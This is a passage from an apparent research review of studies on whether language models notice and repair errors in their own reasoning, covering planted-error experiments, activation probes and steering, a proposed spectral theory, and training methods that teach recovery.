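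Cui and colleagues partly separated role from authorship by putting the altered trace in the prompt but introducing it as the model's own previous thought. Their models often adopted the false result, whereas Tsui's usually recovered from errors in the user's message. The label "your previous thought" could explain the difference, but so could the long multiplications, which are much harder to check than a grade-school problem. A better test would put the same wrong solution in the user's message in two conditions, attributing it to the user in one and to the model in the other.

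*The Self-Correction Illusion* extends the comparison to AI agents, which also receive text from software tools. It places an identical wrong claim in the agent's own thought, a user's message, a tool's response or a system message, to test whether the role label alone changes how readily the agent corrects it. Because the design includes several outside sources, it can show whether agents more readily correct errors from any outside source or only those from users.

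If models miss errors because the errors are in their own turn, a practical remedy is to show a model's output to another model, or to the same model in a new conversation, as if someone else had written it. Tsui suggests that multi-agent systems could partly avoid the blind spot this way. The results for planted errors make this plausible for models without long reasoning. They give less reason to expect a benefit for reasoning models, which did about as well with the error in their own turn as in the user's message. The benefit may also be smaller for natural mistakes, since three ordinary models of 7 or 8 billion parameters caught only 4–11% of their own earlier errors when Tsui presented those errors in the user's message.

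## What the models' internal activations show

The experiments described so far measure only what models write, so they can't show whether a model detected an error it never mentioned. Some researchers have therefore studied the models' activations, which are the lists of numbers, often several thousand long, that each layer of a model produces for each token. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before it, and the last layer's activations determine the probabilities for the next token.

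A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers train it on labelled examples, such as activations from right and wrong solutions, until the total tends to be high for one group and low for the other. They can compute a difference-of-means direction without training, by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's. If a model had only two activations, averaging (3, 1) in wrong solutions and (1, 2) in right ones, subtracting the right average from the wrong one would give the direction (2, −1).

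AUROC measures how well a probe separates two groups. It is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen wrong solution a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUROC means the activations contain information that distinguishes the groups, but the model may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers add a direction to the activations or subtract it while the model runs (called steering) and check whether the output changes.

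### A direction for the conversational role

Tsui used these methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, two of the 14 ordinary models from the blind-spot tests. For each problem, Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of the planted error, once with the error in the model's turn and once with it in the user's message. Subtracting the user-message activations from the model-turn activations and averaging the differences gives the conversational-role direction. From the middle layers onward, the directions computed from the three test sets were much more similar than chance would explain, so the direction does not depend on one kind of problem.

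Tsui then put the error in the model's turn and subtracted multiples of the direction at that one token, in layer 13. The direction always came from GSM8K-SC. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The random direction has the same length as the real one, and "opposite" means Tsui added the direction instead of subtracting it.

| Model and test set | No steering | Subtracted ×3 | Subtracted ×5 | Random ×5 | Opposite ×5 | Error in user's message |
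|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K-SC | 1.9 | 25.8 | 31.4 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 65.2 |
| Llama, SCLI5 | 13.6 | 48.6 | 27.3 | 12.2 | 0.0 | 79.7 |
| Llama, PRM800K-SC | 2.0 | 13.4 | 12.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen, GSM8K-SC | 19.0 | 31.4 | 60.8 | 19.2 | 27.6 | 89.5 |
| Qwen, SCLI5 | 55.9 | 63.3 | 66.4 | 64.3 | 72.4 | 68.2 |
| Qwen, PRM800K-SC | 14.1 | 20.5 | 26.6 | 14.3 | 10.7 | 57.6 |

On GSM8K-SC, steering closed nearly half of Llama's gap between the two placements. Steering in a random direction had almost no effect there, and steering in the opposite direction removed nearly all the remaining corrections, so the effect doesn't come just from disturbing the model.

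The results on the trivial SCLI5 questions are less clear. Llama's accuracy rose to 48.6%, then fell to 27.3% when Tsui applied the direction more strongly. A random direction at three times the normal length reduced accuracy to zero, so random disturbances can change accuracy on this set. For Qwen, the opposite direction helped more than the real one. Tsui notes that Qwen's blind spot on these questions was too small to separate the conditions.

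Subtracting the direction once should move the average internal activation to the average external one, but it raised Llama's accuracy on GSM8K-SC only from 1.9% to 3.4%. The large gains required subtracting three to five times as much. This may be partly because Tsui steered at a single token and left the activations for the rest of the wrong solution unchanged.

At the highest steering strength, Llama sometimes wrote the header that opens a new assistant turn before it corrected the error. Tsui describes this as though the model's own output had become a user message. This behavior also fits the simpler possibility that the direction partly encodes whether a message has just ended and a reply is due. Steering can't separate that from whose text it is.

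Tsui also found that "Wait" moves the activations only slightly along this direction towards the external state, by 0.09 times the average difference for Llama and 0.01 times for Qwen. Even a shift of the full difference had little effect on Llama. Yet "Wait" raised accuracy on PRM800K-SC from 2.0% to 19.4% for Llama and from 14.1% to 44.2% for Qwen. It must therefore work mostly through something other than movement along this direction at layer 13. Tsui suggests that models learn in pretraining that such words come before a re-examination, but did not test this.

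### The critique vector

Using 1,000 GSM8K training questions, Phan and colleagues compared reasoning models' activations in runs where both the trace and the answer were right with those in runs where the model silently repaired a planted error. They averaged each group's activations over the tokens of the final answer, then subtracted the first group's average from the second's. They call the resulting direction the critique vector.

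To interpret the vectors, the researchers used the logit lens, which treats a vector as if it were the model's final activations and lists the tokens it would make more likely. For Qwen3-4B, the list included "wrongly", "Nope" and "Actually". For the 32B R1-Distill model, it included "Wait", "however" and several Chinese words for "but". These lists come from layers 29 and 57, but the steering was in layers 21 and 44, so the lists don't exactly describe the vectors that changed the models' behaviour.

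Phan and colleagues first steered models that had been asked to find the wrong step in a written solution. They used BIG-Bench Mistake and ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions in which people have marked the first error. Adding the vector raised overall accuracy for all four models, by 1.8 to 2.5 percentage points on ProcessBench and 1.3 to 7.3 on BIG-Bench Mistake, and subtracting it lowered their accuracy. In one example, the 32B model had accepted a calculation that gave 9 + 20 as 30, but it found the mistake when steered.

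Part of this gain may come from the model objecting more readily, since steering sometimes made Qwen3-4B find fault with correct solutions. But that alone would not produce the gain, because the model also has to name the right step. Phan and colleagues used the model's input embedding of the word "wrong" as a control, and it had no consistent effect. This control is weaker than Tsui's random direction, because Phan and colleagues don't report matching its length to the critique vector's.

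Steering had a much larger effect on planted errors. Phan and colleagues had the models continue from GSM8K-Error and added "Wait" each time a model tried to end its trace. Qwen3-4B answered 77% correctly without steering, nearly 90% with the vector added and slightly more than 50% with it subtracted. The unsteered figure is higher than this model's 63% in the main experiment, perhaps because the steering runs used more random sampling. Adding the vector still helped after several rounds of "Wait" had lengthened the reasoning.

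Adding the vector helped only slightly on problems without a planted error. Across four models and four test sets, it raised accuracy in seven cases, left it unchanged in seven and lowered it in two, although Phan and colleagues report consistent gains. One of the largest gains, from 57.7% to 62.9% for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, is hard to interpret because they report about 96% for the same model and test set elsewhere in the paper. They suggest that a vector derived from simple arithmetic slips helps little on problems like those in AIME, where models fail because they lack knowledge.

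### Detection, or only a changed context?

A linear probe separated the two kinds of run almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on GSM8K and 0.996 on MATH-500. But activations depend on all the preceding text, and in one group that text includes a trace with a false sum and a wrong conclusion, so a probe could separate the groups even if the model had detected nothing. On GSM8K the separation was high almost from the first layers, which fits a difference in context better than it fits the model having checked the trace.

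Phan and colleagues reply to this objection with two tests. In the first, they applied the same probe to runs in which the model did not repair the planted error and gave a wrong answer. The probe labelled 64–68% of these runs "recovered", compared with at least 98.6% of the runs that had recovered. Phan and colleagues consider 64–68% close to the 50% expected from guessing and conclude that the probe tracks repair.

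The probe's results on unrepaired runs should be compared with its results on runs with correct traces, not with guessing. The probe had learned not to give that label to runs with correct traces, and it almost never did. If it responded only to repair, it should have almost never labeled unrepaired runs that way either, but it did so about two-thirds of the time. A faulty trace was therefore often enough to get the label. The remaining difference between repaired and unrepaired runs suggests that the probe also responds to something besides the fault.

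In their second, better test, they trained a new probe to separate recovered from unrecovered runs. It reached an AUROC of 0.89–0.99 on GSM8K and 0.86–0.96 on MATH-500. All the runs had faulty traces, so a corrupted trace can't explain this result. However, the activations come from the final answer. In a recovered run, that answer contains correct working that contradicts the trace, and the probe may only be detecting this contradiction after the model has written it. The problems the models failed to recover on may also have been harder.

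More convincing evidence would come from a probe that predicted which errors the model would later repair, using only activations from the trace, before the answer began. The steering results show that the vector can make repair more likely, whatever it represents, but they don't show that a model had silently detected the error in a case like Janet's eggs.

### A signal that predicts errors but did not fix them

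In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (May 2026) studied models' own errors. They had nine models solve MATH-500 problems and, for each model, trained a probe on the activations at the last token of 100 solutions to predict whether the final answer was wrong. The probe for Qwen2.5-3B had an AUROC of 0.95. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, what appears to be the same model (the paper doesn't name it) averaged 4.55 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

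One example asks how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 litres a day. Qwen2.5-3B correctly found 260 litres a day but multiplied by 30 instead of 7. It rated its confidence as 5, while the probe's estimated probability of an error was 0.93.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their errors internally but conceal them. To show that the text does not reveal the errors, they trained a classifier on word frequencies in the first step of each solution. Its AUROC was 0.59, compared with 0.79 for a probe on the activations at that point. But word frequencies can't establish whether arithmetic is correct, so the classifier's low score doesn't show that the errors are hidden from a reader. In the cow solution, for example, a reader can see that the text wrongly treats a week as 30 days.

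The 0.95 is also the highest of the five scores on separate test problems. Three other non-reasoning models scored between 0.72 and 0.81, and the only reasoning model, the 7B R1-Distill, scored 0.852.

A probe can also predict wrong answers by recognizing hard problems. Yuan and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Wrong solutions had clearly higher error scores in three of four ordinary models. In the reasoning model, wrong solutions had slightly lower scores than right ones, but the comparison included only 14 suitable problems and the difference could easily be due to chance. This comparison therefore provides no evidence that the probe detects errors rather than difficulty in reasoning models. The paper's limit of 1,024 tokens may also have cut off some of the reasoning model's traces, and a probe could recognize an unfinished trace without detecting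 a mistake.

They then tried to use the signal to improve accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, in four ways:

- Subtracting the probe's error direction changed accuracy by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
- Choosing the attempt with the lowest error score out of 12 gave 62% for the 3B model and 70% for the 7B model. Taking the most common answer gave 75% for both.
- Asking the model to review every solution lowered accuracy by three points. Asking only when the solution was actually wrong raised it by one point.
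- Blending in activations from a correct solution in equal parts reduced accuracy from 65% to 0% for the 3B model and from 33% to 7% for the 7B model.

Subtracting the error direction produced the one larger gain, raising accuracy from 33% to 47% on problems the 7B model solved only sometimes. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 15 problems, so the model may have solved just two more.

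Yuan and colleagues compare the signal to a thermometer, which can measure a fever but not cure it. The second result also casts doubt on the measurement. For about 90% of problems, at least one of the 12 attempts was right, so a probe that reliably detected errors in individual solutions should have chosen well among them. It did little better than a random choice, which suggests that much of its high AUROC came from differences between problems.

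### Can an internal error signal drive repair?

Phan and colleagues conclude that an internal critique signal drives correction, while Yuan and colleagues conclude that their error signal can't drive it. Their experiments differ in nearly every respect.

| | Critique vector | Error probe |
|---|---|---|
| Models steered | Four reasoning models, 4B to 32B | Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, not reasoning models |
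| Errors | Mainly planted arithmetic errors | The models' own, on MATH-500 |
| Source of the signal | Final answers after silent repair | Last token of right and wrong solutions |
| Direction | Difference of means | Weights of a trained probe |
| Main intervention | Adding it or subtracting it | Subtracting it |
| Effect on accuracy | Large for some planted errors, small without them | Small or harmful |

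Whether the error direction is added or subtracted may matter most. Yuan and colleagues subtracted it because they expected correct reasoning to remain. But if the signal works as a warning, subtracting it removes the warning and leaves the error. Their result is evidence against the signal causing the errors, but they didn't try adding the direction, so they didn't test whether a stronger signal would lead the model to check its work more or repair errors. The blending experiment doesn't test this either, because the inserted activations came from a different text and may have disrupted the computation for that reason alone.

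The errors also differ in how easily a model can repair them, since it may lack the knowledge to fix its own mistake on a competition problem. The two studies agree fairly well on problems without planted errors, where steering with the critique vector mostly gained a few points or none. They disagree largely about planted errors, which Yuan and colleagues did not test.

The evidence best supports the limited claim that steering can make reasoning models re-examine their work and repair errors they were already able to fix. Researchers don't yet know whether a signal that arises without steering does the same. They could settle more of the dispute by adding and subtracting both directions in the same reasoning models, on planted errors and on the models' own errors.

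### A proposed mathematical explanation of the blind spot

In July 2026, Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, proposed a general theory. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the activations and describe how each step of generation passes it on with a matrix, J. Multiplying the matrices for all the steps gives

F = J₁ × J₂ × … × J_T

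The eigenvalues of F are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks certain directions, and its spectral radius, ρ, is the largest of their absolute values. The main theorem is that a model has a self-correction blind spot if and only if ρ is at least 1.

The proof assumes that each step can amplify a disturbance only by a limited amount, that activations change by smooth additions, and that F has a single largest eigenvalue. These assumptions imply, by standard mathematics, that repeatedly applying F makes every disturbance die out when ρ is below 1, and that some disturbances persist otherwise. They do not establish the connection to self-correction. Petrova and Vejsiu argue that a persistent disturbance makes the model confident in the wrong continuation, but a larger disturbance could just as well be easier to detect.

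The theory also misdescribes how these models work. In the theory, each token's activations are the previous token's activations with something added. In a transformer, the design behind these language models, such additions happen from layer to layer within a token, and earlier tokens influence later ones through attention.

A second theorem states that a correction marker such as "Wait" works if and only if the relative size of the disturbance it causes, κ, exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). In the proof, Petrova and Vejsiu derive the opposite condition, that κ must be below this value, and then reverse it without a valid argument. When ρ is 1 or more, which is where the first theorem places the blind spot, the threshold is zero or negative, and they call it "vacuous". They explain the success of "Wait" using ρ = 0.95, although they estimate ρ at 1.22 and 1.31 for the two ordinary language models.

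The paper reports measurements for two ordinary language models and two reasoning models. The ordinary models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, had blind spots of 64% and 62%. The reasoning models, the 7B R1-Distill model and QwQ-32B, had blind spots of 10% and 7%, and their estimated ρ values were 0.81 and 0.74. This is the predicted pattern, but with only two models of each kind, any quantity that differs between the groups would fit equally well. The paper also claims to predict the size of the blind spot to within about 3 percentage points. That figure comes from a line fitted to the data, since the theorem predicts only whether a blind spot exists.

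The reported numbers are also inconsistent. The main results list an average blind spot across the four models of 64.5% without intervention, but the individual figures average about 36%. The higher figure matches Tsui's average for 14 models, none of them reasoning models. Other researchers would need to repeat the measurements before the results could count as support for the theory.

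## Training experiments: where the habit of repair comes from

Steering and the word "Wait" can make models repair errors they would otherwise leave in place, so the models must already have learned how. Training experiments are meant to show when they learn it and why some do it without a prompt.

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, mostly from the web. It then learns to imitate example answers or reasoning traces, and many reasoning models go through reinforcement learning after that.

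Models can already recover from planted errors during pretraining, though they seldom point out the error unless prompted. Training one model to imitate a few thousand traces made it recover far more often without a prompt. Reinforcement learning that starts from flawed traces also seems to help, but it is unclear how much of the gain in accuracy comes from better repair.

### Planted errors during pretraining

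In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Shah and colleagues at the company Essential AI tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open family of models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. The researchers mostly used larger models to introduce small errors that led to wrong answers in worked solutions. They then added "Wait," and let the checkpoint continue. The six test sets covered mathematics, logic, code and general knowledge.

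In 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and test set, the model answered at least one altered problem correctly. This standard is easy to meet, because each set had at least 605 problems and a lucky guess counted.

On GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned-up version of GSM8K, accuracy rose with the logarithm of training compute (correlation 0.84). Nearly all of the rise came from answers that acknowledged a mistake. The share of problems solved that way correlated strongly with training compute (0.86), while the share solved without any acknowledgement did not (−0.01). Early in its training, after 198 billion tokens, a 7B model wrote, "Wait, we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8."

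Some of this improvement must come from the models getting better at mathematics, which would raise accuracy with or without a planted error. But that alone would not explain why they acknowledged mistakes more often.

Shah and colleagues also compared "Wait," with adding nothing and with adding "Wait, I made a mistake". When they added nothing, the models recovered more often as training progressed, but mostly without mentioning the error. The accuracy after "Wait," fitted a simple formula:

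accuracy after "Wait," = e × T + (1 − e) × S

Here e is the share of answers in which the model acknowledges a mistake after "Wait,", T is its accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and S is the share of problems it solves without acknowledging a mistake when nothing is added. If e were 0.4, T 0.5 and S 0.1, the formula would give 0.26. Adding "Wait," therefore helped to the extent that it led the model to acknowledge a mistake.

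This supports Tsui's untested suggestion that models learn in pretraining what usually follows a word like "Wait". But pretrained models do not yet have separate user and assistant turns, so the blind spot as Tsui defines it can only appear in later training.

### Correction markers in the training data

Tsui attributes the blind spot to a lack of corrections in the examples that models imitate after pretraining. Tsui counted how often seven correction markers ("Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm") appeared in eight datasets of such examples. In five datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, the median example had none, and 95% of examples had at most one. The median example had 30 in Mixture-of-Thoughts and 170 in OpenThoughts3, which both consist of output from reasoning models.

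These counts are per example, and reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers, so the counts exaggerate the difference in marker density. Words such as "but" and "however" also have many uses besides correction. The median was also 0 in s1K-1.1, the dataset behind the s1.1 reasoning models, which is hard to explain. Either models can learn to reason at length from data with few markers, or the count missed part of each example.

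Ordinary models used more of these markers when the error was in the user's message than when it was in their own turn: 180% more on GSM8K-SC and 74% more on PRM800K-SC.

To test the explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 short examples from Mixture-of-Thoughts. The training made two passes over the examples and used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. The blind spot fell by 76.0%. Over 98% of the examples were not about mathematics, so better arithmetic probably doesn't explain why the model recovered more often.

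Because the blind spot is one minus a ratio, it also shrinks if accuracy on errors in the user's message falls. To show how much this matters, the last column of the table recalculates the fine-tuned model's blind spot using the original model's accuracy on those errors. All figures are percentages.

| Test set | External error, before and after | Internal error, before and after | Blind spot, before and after | Recalculated |
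|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7 → 67.8 | 13.6 → 61.9 | 82.9 → 8.8 | 22.3 |
| GSM8K-SC | 65.2 → 55.6 | 1.9 → 36.3 | 97.1 → 34.7 | 44.3 |
| PRM800K-SC | 18.1 → 29.5 | 2.0 → 23.2 | 88.9 → 21.2 | −28.2 |

External accuracy fell on two of the three sets, which makes the improvement there look somewhat larger than it was, but most of that improvement remains after the recalculation. External accuracy rose on the third set, PRM800K-SC. The gains on internal errors are large on all three sets.

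Tsui also compared two R1-Distill models with ordinary Llama models and found a blind spot 84.1% smaller on average, with a reduction of about 77% for the 8B model and 98% for the 70B one. DeepSeek trained both distilled models on about 600,000 examples. The 8B one answered 59.9% of GSM8K-SC problems correctly with the error in its own turn, while the model Tsui trained on 5,306 examples answered only 36.3% correctly, so the almost equal reductions in their blind spots are misleading. The 8B comparison is also not a strict before-and-after test, since DeepSeek started from the pretrained Llama model and Tsui compared the result with Meta's instruction-tuned version.

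All these models learned by imitation, so the results do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. They show that a model can acquire the habit of repair by imitating a reasoning model, though the distilled models imitated one trained with reinforcement learning.

### Do the corrections themselves matter?

A model that imitates long traces may learn only to keep writing instead of ending its turn. That would reduce the blind spot even if the traces contained no corrections. Tsui fine-tuned on an altered version of the same data as a control and concluded that the corrections account for a large share of the effect. But the control solutions still included going through multiple-choice options and eliminating the wrong ones, which resembles correction.

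*First Try Matters* (2025) varied the amount of correction in the training data more directly. The researchers collected two traces by Qwen3-8B for each of about 6,000 maths problems. In one, the model changed a wrong answer to a right one, and in the other it only confirmed an answer that was already right. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mixtures with between 0 and 100% correcting traces. A higher share of correcting traces brought no additional benefit.

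The experiment did not use planted errors, so it does not contradict Tsui's result. It suggests that the benefit of imitating traces may come more from examples of checking answers than from examples of correcting mistakes, since even the confirming traces contained checks.

### Teaching correction with artificial errors

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to teach models to correct themselves without reinforcement learning or another model's traces. They borrowed their method from self-driving research, where developers shift the simulated camera off course and train the system to steer back.

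The experiments used three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5-Math, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles in which at least one empty cell always has only one possible number. For each model and task, one version trained on correct solutions only, and another trained on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four errors.

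To insert an error, the researchers replaced a correct step with three lines. In their example, the first line gives 9,872 + 86,380 as 106,252, the second reads "Ah! I made a mistake", and the third gives the correct sum, 96,252. The wrong line stayed in the model's input during training, but the researchers masked it, leaving it out of the loss (the measure of prediction error that training reduces). The model therefore learned to write the admission and the correction, but not the error.

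The training barely improved accuracy on 1,000 test problems. Gains in multiplication were below 5 percentage points. In Sudoku they were about 10 points for Qwen and Llama and zero for Gemma. Training on correct solutions alone already gave Qwen 92% accuracy in multiplication, so it had little room to improve, but Llama scored only 2%.

Wu and colleagues then cut solutions off just after an error and let the models trained on errors continue. Some errors were artificial, made by the program that had produced the training errors, and others were natural, made by the models trained only on correct solutions. In multiplication, Qwen noticed 100% of the artificial errors and corrected 99%. It noticed 78% of the natural errors and corrected 40%. The other models did worse. Gemma noticed 83% of the artificial errors in multiplication but only 20% of the natural ones, and in Sudoku Qwen noticed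 94% of the artificial errors but only 8% of the natural ones.

After admitting a mistake, the models sometimes wrote the same wrong line again. Wu and colleagues say this almost always happened when a model noticed an error without correcting it, but their figures for Qwen in multiplication suggest it was less common. Qwen noticed a natural error without correcting it in 38% of all cases, while it repeated the original error in about 15% of all cases, or 25% of its failures to correct a natural error.

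They attribute the failure to a mismatch between where the artificial errors occurred and where the models make their own. The program put errors at random places, including many steps that the model would have done correctly. The wrong lines themselves were realistic. For 95% or more of a sample of 100 natural multiplication errors per model, the program produced exactly the same wrong line at least once in 10,000 tries.

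This could explain both results. A model can detect an artificial error because the line differs from what it would have written. It can't detect its own errors this way, because they are what it would have written, and if it recalculates in the same way, it will get the same wrong number. Training on artificial errors therefore may not help with steps the model cannot do reliably.

Difficulty of checking is a less likely explanation. Wu and colleagues added Sudoku because checking a move is much easier than finding one, yet most natural errors still went unnoticed. They also suggest that their results help explain why reinforcement learning, which uses the model's own attempts, works better. This is plausible, but they did not train a model with reinforcement learning for comparison.

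*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes a similar gap between noticing an error and repairing it. In its system, a model can signal a return to an earlier step, and software then deletes the failed attempt and inserts a short note about what went wrong. Training on failed steps taught the model to send the signal but not how to continue after the note, so the researchers had to add examples of continuations.

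### Why Tsui's fine-tuning succeeded

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because they measured success on different errors. Tsui tested the fine-tuned model on planted errors, and Wu and colleagues' method also succeeded on those, at least with Qwen in multiplication. Their method failed on natural errors, but Tsui doesn't report testing the fine-tuned model on natural errors.

The models also differed in what they could already do. Llama-3.1-8B could solve most of the grade-school problems when the error came from the user, so it mainly had to learn to do the same when the error was in its own turn. A 1B model that gets 2% of multiplications right has much less existing ability to build on.

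The training examples may matter too. Tsui used examples from a reasoning model that re-examined its work in many ways, whereas Wu and colleagues used one fixed phrase that always followed an error. A model could learn to produce that phrase when a line looks out of place, without learning to check anything. No experiment has varied the examples while keeping the model and the test errors the same.

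The stage of training at which models see corrections could also matter. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) inserted errors and corrections into the training data of models that identify peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. This improved precision for all nine species tested when done in pretraining, but had a negligible effect when done only in fine-tuning, after which the models never used the marker that signals a correction. This is only weak evidence about reasoning models, which are very different from these peptide models.

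### Reinforcement learning from flawed beginnings

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards repair only when a model happens to make an error and fix it, and it leaves many errors in place. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) reports that after such training, early errors typically carried through to the end in traces with wrong answers. Because the researchers selected traces for their wrong answers, this finding does not show how often the model repaired errors in other traces.

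Some researchers therefore start the model's attempts from text that is already going wrong. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) did this with the 1.5B R1-Distill model in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, mainly to get more out of easy questions. If every attempt at a question succeeds, the model learns nothing from it. The strength of the learning signal is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success. This square root is 0.22 when p is 0.95 and peaks at 0.5 when p is 0.5.

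The researchers sampled 128 attempts at each of 7,500 maths questions and chose the 2,147 questions that the model got right 121 to 127 times. For each of these, they cut a wrong attempt at nine points and kept the opening from which the model's success rate was closest to 50%. The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests after training from different starting points.

| Training questions | Average accuracy (%) |
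|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 40.6 |
| All 7,500 | 40.9 |
| The 2,147 easy ones | 40.7 |
| The 2,147 easy ones, with wrong openings | 44.5 |
| 2,147 questions of medium difficulty, without openings | 44.0 |

The wrong openings made the easy questions useful for training again. But medium-difficulty questions helped almost as much without any planted text, so most of the gain could come from training on harder problems rather than from learning to repair errors.

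Kim and colleagues also tested recovery directly by giving the models misleading openings. Accuracy fell more slowly for models trained on wrong openings than for those trained conventionally. But the models trained on wrong openings also benefited less from correct ones. The training therefore seems to have made the models somewhat more likely to depart from earlier reasoning, whether or not it was sound.

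In *DenoiseRL*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) took pretrained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and trained them to solve problems starting from the opening of a wrong solution by a weaker 1.5B model. They adjusted the length of each opening to keep the success rate near 75%. For example, if all 16 attempts at a problem succeeded, the next opening included another 5% of the wrong solution. Training rewarded only the final answer and did not teach the model to write the opening.

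The table shows the 4B model's average accuracy on four maths tests and one of general reasoning.

| Opening used in training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 39.6 |
| Correct, by the weaker model | 36.6 |
| Random tokens | 40.5 |
| Wrong, by the 4B model before training | 40.7 |
| Wrong, by the weaker model | 42.2 |

The 8B model gained 1.9 points from the weaker model's wrong openings. In a separate experiment, a 7B model learned household tasks in a text-based simulation, and its success rate in unfamiliar surroundings rose from 79.9% to 88.1%.

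Xu and colleagues conclude from the poor result with correct openings that the gains come from learning to recover. That control has the same weakness as before, because a correct opening makes an easy problem even easier and leaves less to learn. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reports that correct openings do help on problems that are too hard. Both results fit the idea that an opening is useful when it brings the chance of success closer to 50%. Random tokens also produced about a third of the gain, although they contain no reasoning to repair. A difference of a point or two could be partly chance.

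The models also wrote nearly twice as much per answer during this training (1,843 tokens on average, compared with 974), and longer reasoning can raise accuracy by itself.

The best evidence of repair in the study comes from the training problems. In a run with fixed-length openings, the 4B model's own earlier errors lowered its accuracy by 14.9 points on average, but by only 2.2 points late in training. The weaker model's errors lowered it by 6.9 points on average and 3.9 late in training. Xu and colleagues print examples of explicit repair. In one, the opening wrongly gives 392 as the sum of a school's possible enrolments. The model writes "Let's re-evaluate the problem step by step", finds all nine possible enrolments and gets the correct sum of 1,575. Xu and colleagues do not report how often such repairs occur on new problems with planted errors.

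The same approach can target harmful reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025), from researchers at Meta, describes reinforcement learning on a mixture of ordinary requests and requests whose traces began with deliberately flawed reasoning about safety. The training rewarded the model for overriding that reasoning. The researchers report substantially better safety, fewer needless refusals and more frequent self-reflection, without longer reasoning. The models also continued to respond safely after repeated attempts to override their reasoning, which is better evidence of repair than more reflection alone.

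## Whether planted errors behave like the model's own errors

The errors that matter outside experiments are the model's own, and models seem to repair these much less often than planted ones. Once a reasoning model has reached a wrong answer, it usually keeps it, except perhaps on easier problems. But a model's own errors come mostly from problems it finds hard, so low repair rates don't prove that it checks its own work less carefully than planted text.

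### Why a planted error may mislead

A planted error may be too easy to notice, because the model would not have written that line. Wu and colleagues' small models caught artificial errors far more often than natural ones. In Xu and colleagues' training runs, a 4B model's own earlier errors lowered its accuracy about twice as much as a weaker model's errors did. A planted error may also be too easy to fix. Any reasoning model can add 3 and 4 correctly, so it can repair "3 + 4 = 6" by doing the sum again. But a model that misreads a question or misremembers a theorem will probably make the same mistake when it checks.

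Planted errors can also make models look worse than they are. A model asked about a polynomial would rarely start writing about photosynthesis on its own, so poor recovery from such an opening may matter little in practice.

Planting an error still lets the experimenter show separately that the model knows enough to correct it. But Tsui cautions that the average blind spot of 64.5% applies only to the controlled test and does not show how often models leave their mistakes uncorrected in everyday use.

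### When the first step is wrong

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, studied first steps that models had written themselves. They ran the 7B R1-Distill model and Qwen3-8B 64 times on each of 60 AIME problems. They defined the first step as everything before the first "Alternatively", which usually marks a change of approach. ("Wait" was too common and "Let me verify" too rare.) They closed the trace right after the first step, made the model answer, and counted the step as wrong if that answer was wrong. They then compared whether the first step was right with whether the full trace's final answer was right, leaving out problems that a model got right every time or wrong every time.

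The 7B model's final answers were right about 40 percentage points less often after a wrong first step, and the correlation between first-step and final-answer correctness was 0.60. Liao and colleagues conclude that early errors carry through to the final answer and that people have overestimated models' ability to correct themselves.

Differences in difficulty between problems could produce this pattern even if the first step had no influence on the final answer. Suppose a model gets 90% of first steps and 90% of final answers right on an easy problem, and 10% of each on a hard one, and that the two are independent within each problem. Pooling the problems gives 82% correct answers after a right first step and 18% after a wrong one, a gap of 64 points.

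The researchers partly addressed this by grouping the problems by difficulty. The gap was 43 points for problems the model solved in up to a third of its attempts, and 33 points for those it solved in more than two-thirds. If the first step made no difference within a problem, the gap in the hardest group could be at most 33 points, because accuracy after a right first step could not exceed 33%. Since the gap was 43 points, attempts at the same problem ended better when the first step was right.

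But a "wrong" first step need not contain an error. It may stop before the model has worked out the answer, and closing the trace then forces the model to guess. The 40 points may partly reflect whether the model had already solved the problem by the time it wrote "Alternatively".

Liao and colleagues also built LaBoR, a small benchmark that tests models on 53 competition problems with and without a wrong first step. The 7B R1-Distill model wrote the first steps, and they kept only those after which both that model and the 14B version reached a wrong answer. Seven of eight open reasoning models lost between 3.7 and 11.4 points when their trace began with the wrong step, while the largest, Qwen3-235B, lost none. One problem is worth 1.9 points, so the losses equal roughly two to six problems.

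That is far less than 40 points, although the selection favoured harmful steps. Even the best model scored only 47.2%, so scores had less room to fall, and most models were continuing another model's text. Still, the result suggests that the wording of the first step causes only part of the 40-point gap.

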